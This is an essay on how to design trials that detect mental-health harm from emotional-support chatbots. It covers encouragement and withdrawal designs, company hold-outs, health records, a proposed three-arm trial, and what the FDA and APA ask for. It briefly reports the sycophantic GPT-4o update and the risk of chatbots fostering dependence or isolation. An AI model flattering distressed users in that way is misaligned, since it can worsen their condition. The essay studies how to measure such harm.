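### Changing how much people use a chatbot

Researchers usually can't stop people from using ChatGPT, but they can randomly encourage some of them to use it. This is useful for studying harm from ordinary use of a product that anyone can download. Suppose that 60% of the encouraged group use a chatbot for emotional support, compared with 20% of the others, and that 7.8% of the encouraged group deteriorate, compared with 6.6%. The effect of using the chatbot is the effect on the outcome divided by the effect on use:

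(7.8% − 6.6%) / (60% − 20%) = 3 percentage points.

The calculation assumes that encouragement affects people only by changing whether they use the chatbot. A weekly message suggesting they talk to it when they feel low could break this assumption by reminding them how they feel. The result also applies only to people whose behaviour the encouragement changes, so researchers would learn little about the keenest users, who would have used the chatbot anyway. Because many people ignore encouragement, detecting the same three-point harm would require about 7,300 people in each group. Researchers could instead encourage existing users to cut down, which would be easier to justify if they suspect harm.

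A randomized withdrawal study takes people who already use a chatbot and asks a random half of them to stop for a month. It could detect dependence, or show that people sleep better or see more of their friends without the chatbot. But distress after stopping can mean either that the chatbot was helping or that the person had become dependent on it. Following people for longer could help separate the two, since withdrawal symptoms should fade while the loss of real help might not. Some people will also switch to another chatbot, and the design misses anyone who was harmed and quit before the study began.

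Companies could run the largest experiments by withholding a new feature, such as longer memory, from a random 1% of users. With 10 million users, that is 100,000 people, enough to detect harms that no ordinary trial could. But this design compares two versions of a product, so it can't show whether either is better than no chatbot. And if the company measures only ratings and minutes of use, it may conclude that a harmful feature is a success.

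### Evidence from relatives and health records

A friend or relative may notice that someone has become secretive, stopped going out or begun to talk about a special mission. Researchers could ask each participant to choose someone who would answer a few questions every three months. Relatives who dislike AI might blame it for any change, so the questions should cover the participant's behaviour, not the chatbot, and researchers should compare the answers between randomized groups. This method works worst for isolated users, who may have nobody to choose and may also be most at risk.

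Health records can reveal serious events even after a person stops answering surveys. *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt* describes a US trial that used such records. Before contacting anyone, the researchers identified outpatients at increased risk from their medical records and randomly assigned all of them to usual care or to an offer of one of two extra programmes. One programme provided online training in coping skills, with messages from a coach. The researchers then looked for suicide attempts in clinical records, insurance claims and death records.

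The results, published in 2022, covered nearly 19,000 patients. Those offered the online training were about 30% more likely to harm themselves over 18 months than those in usual care, though the true increase could have been much smaller. The training was not a chatbot, but the trial shows that well-meant online support may cause harm that a survey of satisfied participants would not reveal.

Health records miss people who suffer without seeking care. They can also make a good chatbot look harmful, because a chatbot that persuades people to see a doctor will increase the number of appointments. Emergency admissions and treated self-harm are safer measures than total visits.

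Long follow-up can detect harms that develop slowly, such as losing touch with friends, and can distinguish lasting harm from temporary discomfort. *The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions* describes a 2016 trial by Enander and colleagues of an online treatment for people preoccupied with flaws in their appearance. Mild adverse events, mostly anxiety early in the trial, affected 32% of the treated group and 13% of a group receiving supportive therapy. By three months these events had subsided in all but four people, and people who had experienced them were about as likely as others to respond to treatment. A researcher who stopped after two weeks might have mistaken a difficult part of the treatment for lasting harm. But in a year-long study, many people will drop out, and some of the control group will probably start using chatbots.

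### When the company replaces the model

A chatbot can change several times during a year-long study. The table shows how each design copes.

| Design | What happens when the model changes |
|---|---|
| Active control with masked clinicians | Researchers can keep one version throughout, but the result may describe a model that few people still use |
| Follow-up of everyone assigned | Researchers can record which version people had and check whether they left after an update |
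| Randomized encouragement | The result describes the product as it changed, not any one version |
| Randomized withdrawal | Researchers can repeat a one-month test after a major update |
| Company hold-out | Each update can become a new experiment if the old version remains available |
| Reports from relatives | Relatives may notice a sudden change, but not know that there was an update |
| Health records | Researchers can compare the dates of serious events with release dates in each group |
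| Long follow-up | The result averages the effects of several models |

Only a hold-out run by the company would have been quick enough to test the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which OpenAI began withdrawing after three days. But the hold-out could have measured only immediate effects, such as whether people slept or acted on impulse.

Experts disagree about whether anyone can evaluate a product that keeps changing. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that Diana Zuckerman, head of a US health research organisation, called such evaluation nearly impossible, especially for an understaffed agency. Nicholas Jacobson, who led the Therabot research, thought developers should keep testing their own systems while the FDA audits the process. Two speakers from MIT wanted companies to give independent researchers a way to test each model with simulated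 users in a crisis.

Simulated conversations can quickly show that a new version gives worse answers, but they can't show how those answers affect people. Jacobson's proposal is practical but leaves companies to look for harm in their own products. Combining the two approaches would let outsiders check each update quickly while a slower trial measures its effects on people.

### A trial that could find harm

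No single design detects every kind of harm, but one large trial could combine several designs. The trial proposed here would recruit 4,500 adults who have at least moderate symptoms of depression or anxiety and do not already use AI for emotional support. It would include people who are in therapy or taking medication, since many real users are. It would exclude anyone in immediate danger and get them urgent help.

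Independent researchers would randomly assign 1,500 people to each of three groups. The first would get a leading general-purpose chatbot and an invitation to use it for emotional support. The second would get the same model in an equally attractive app for hobbies and practical tasks. The third would get no chatbot from the trial. All three could use any other care they wanted.

The main comparison for harm would be between the first and third groups, because it includes harms that both chatbots might cause. The hobby group would help show whether a harm came from emotional conversations or just from spending time with a chatbot. With 1,500 people in each group, the trial could lose a fifth of them and still have the 1,200 per group it needs.

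The biggest threat to this plan is that people in the third group could use a chatbot anyway. If one in three did, a true rise of three percentage points in deterioration would appear as a rise of only two, and the trial would need about 2,900 people remaining in each group at the end. After the first few months, the researchers should check how many people in the third group are using chatbots, without looking at the health results, and recruit more people if necessary.

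Everyone would complete the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 at the start and after one, three, six and twelve months. More frequent questionnaires would give a fuller picture, but *Remote Measurement-Based Care Interventions for Mental Health* warns that tracking can itself cause anxiety and make people more aware of their symptoms. The main measure of benefit would be the average PHQ-9 score at six months. At each visit, the first two groups would also say how satisfied they were and whether their app had helped.

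The researchers would publish a list of harms before recruiting anyone:

| Harm | How the researchers would measure it |
|---|---|
| Reliable deterioration | A rise of at least six points on the PHQ-9 at six months (the main measure of harm) |
| Suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Questionnaires, interviews and health records |
| New delusions or mania | Masked interviews with a random fifth of each group, and reports from a relative |
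| Dependence | Questions about failed attempts to cut down, then a withdrawal test |
| Isolation | Time spent with other people, reported by the participant and a relative |
| Delayed treatment | Cancelled appointments and stopped medication, from records where possible |

After the twelve-month questionnaires, the researchers would ask a random half of those still using the emotional support chatbot to stop for four weeks. They would follow everyone's health records for two years. The company could update its model during the trial, but it would have to tell the researchers when it did, and they would run the same set of simulated conversations on every new version.

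A safety board independent of the company would see each group's results during the trial. If the chatbot had no effect on serious events such as hospital admissions and suicide attempts, each event would be about as likely to happen in the first group as in the third. The board could pause the trial if chance alone would produce a split at least as lopsided as the one observed less than 1% of the time. With 20 events, that would mean 16 or more in the chatbot group, which has a probability of 0.6%. The board would then investigate before deciding whether to end the trial, since repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. It should not stop the trial early because the chatbot seems to help, since slower harms could then be missed.

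Staff would contact anyone in any group whose answers suggested an immediate risk of suicide. This is ethically necessary, but it would probably make the chatbot look safer than it is for someone using it alone.

### What regulators and professional bodies ask for

On 6 November 2025, an advisory committee to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considered a hypothetical chatbot prescribed to adults with major depression. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), members felt that waiting-list controls "may not be ideal". They wanted participants who resemble real patients and analyses of adverse events. For a version sold without a prescription, they wanted independent investigators to run high-quality trials over a substantial period.

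According to the FDA minutes, the committee also asked for measures beyond the PHQ-9, such as everyday functioning and how often a chatbot fails to recognize a safety problem. Members wanted makers to monitor their products after sale for overuse and changes in performance, and to give patients and clinicians a clear way to report adverse events. FDA staff explain in the *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025) that trials usually need a sham or active control because so many people in behavioural health studies respond to a placebo. The control should match the treatment in everything except its therapeutic element.

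These requests concern medical devices, not the general-purpose assistants that most people use. Thomas Hull, the Slingshot researcher who led the first Ash study, told the committee that low-risk wellness products did not need overly prescriptive new rules. Zuckerman objected that wellness and medical products overlap, since a user's mild problem can quickly become a crisis. Hull has a commercial interest, but strict rules could keep useful products from people who have nothing else. Zuckerman's point is still stronger on evidence of harm, because a company's description of its product doesn't determine who confides in it.

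The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025), which also covers general-purpose chatbots, calls for randomized trials with standardized measures and long-term follow-up, and for companies to give independent researchers access to relevant data. It allows untreated control groups in some circumstances, but recommends comparing chatbots with established treatments once there is evidence that the chatbots work and do no harm. It also recommends independent audits of any AI model intended for wellness or mental health support before its release.

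The CONSORT guidelines cover what researchers should report about randomized trials. The guideline on harms was updated in 2022, and Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) updated the general guideline in *CONSORT 2025 statement*. Under the harms guideline, researchers should define harms in advance, explain how and when they assessed them, and state who was masked. *Side-effects of MDMA-assisted psychotherapy* checked eight trials against it and found that they followed a median of 50% of the recommendations. Only three had fully defined both their benefit and harm outcomes in advance. This is a small sample from another field, but it shows that a guideline doesn't ensure that researchers look for harm.

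US policy was still unsettled in 2026. In January, the FDA updated its guidance on low-risk wellness products and on software that supports clinical decisions. The law firm Foley & Lardner describes this guidance as covering technologies such as AI chatbots. In August, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper sets no requirements and that formal policy could be months or years away.

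The paper discusses whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if its maker monitors it closely afterwards. For emotional support, the answer should depend on whether the monitoring includes a comparison group. In the invented table, 72 of the 90 people who got worse were satisfied, so a system that relied on complaints would probably miss most of them. Companies could create a comparison group by randomly delaying access for some patients.

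A trial could meet all these bodies' requirements without reporting how many of the people who got worse were satisfied. Adding a table with this number would take almost no extra work, because most trials could collect data on both satisfaction and worsening in the same questionnaire.

### Cost, privacy, ethics and speed

A small company might not be able to afford a trial of 4,500 people, but results from smaller trials could be combined. If 12 trials with 100 people in each group all defined deterioration in the same way and published the numbers, they would together have the 1,200 people per group needed to detect a rise from 6% to 9%. The trials would have to test similar chatbots, because including a harmless product could make the harm from a dangerous one look smaller. Large companies have less excuse, because they already run experiments on their users and could add symptom questionnaires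 to some of those experiments.

Privacy is a stronger objection. Some people will refuse to share their health records, relatives' reports or conversations about suicide. But researchers can compare hospital admissions between groups without reading anyone's conversations. A separate organisation could match participants to their records and give the researchers only the number of admissions in each group. Participants could also agree to some parts of the study and refuse others, although those who refuse may differ from the rest.

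Giving a chatbot to some distressed people and withholding it from others could harm the first group or deny help to the second. Both ethical objections are weaker when nobody knows which group will do better and everyone keeps their usual care. Assigning people before asking for their consent, as the suicide-prevention trial did, is harder to defend if one group gets a product that researchers suspect is harmful. A company that runs a hold-out and asks users about suicidal thoughts must be ready to help those who say yes, but avoiding the question will not make those users any safer.

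Speed is the hardest problem, because a chatbot may no longer exist by the time a two-year trial of it ends. Patricia Arean, a clinical researcher who spoke to the FDA committee, recommended combining early tests of whether a treatment works with tests in everyday use, and releasing funds in phases. This could save time, but measuring the effects of a year's use would still take at least a year. Hold-outs can test a new version within weeks, while longer trials can study problems likely to outlast any one model, such as dependence and withdrawal from friends. If a trial finds that a chatbot has made people lonelier, its maker could reasonably be asked to show that the next version does not.
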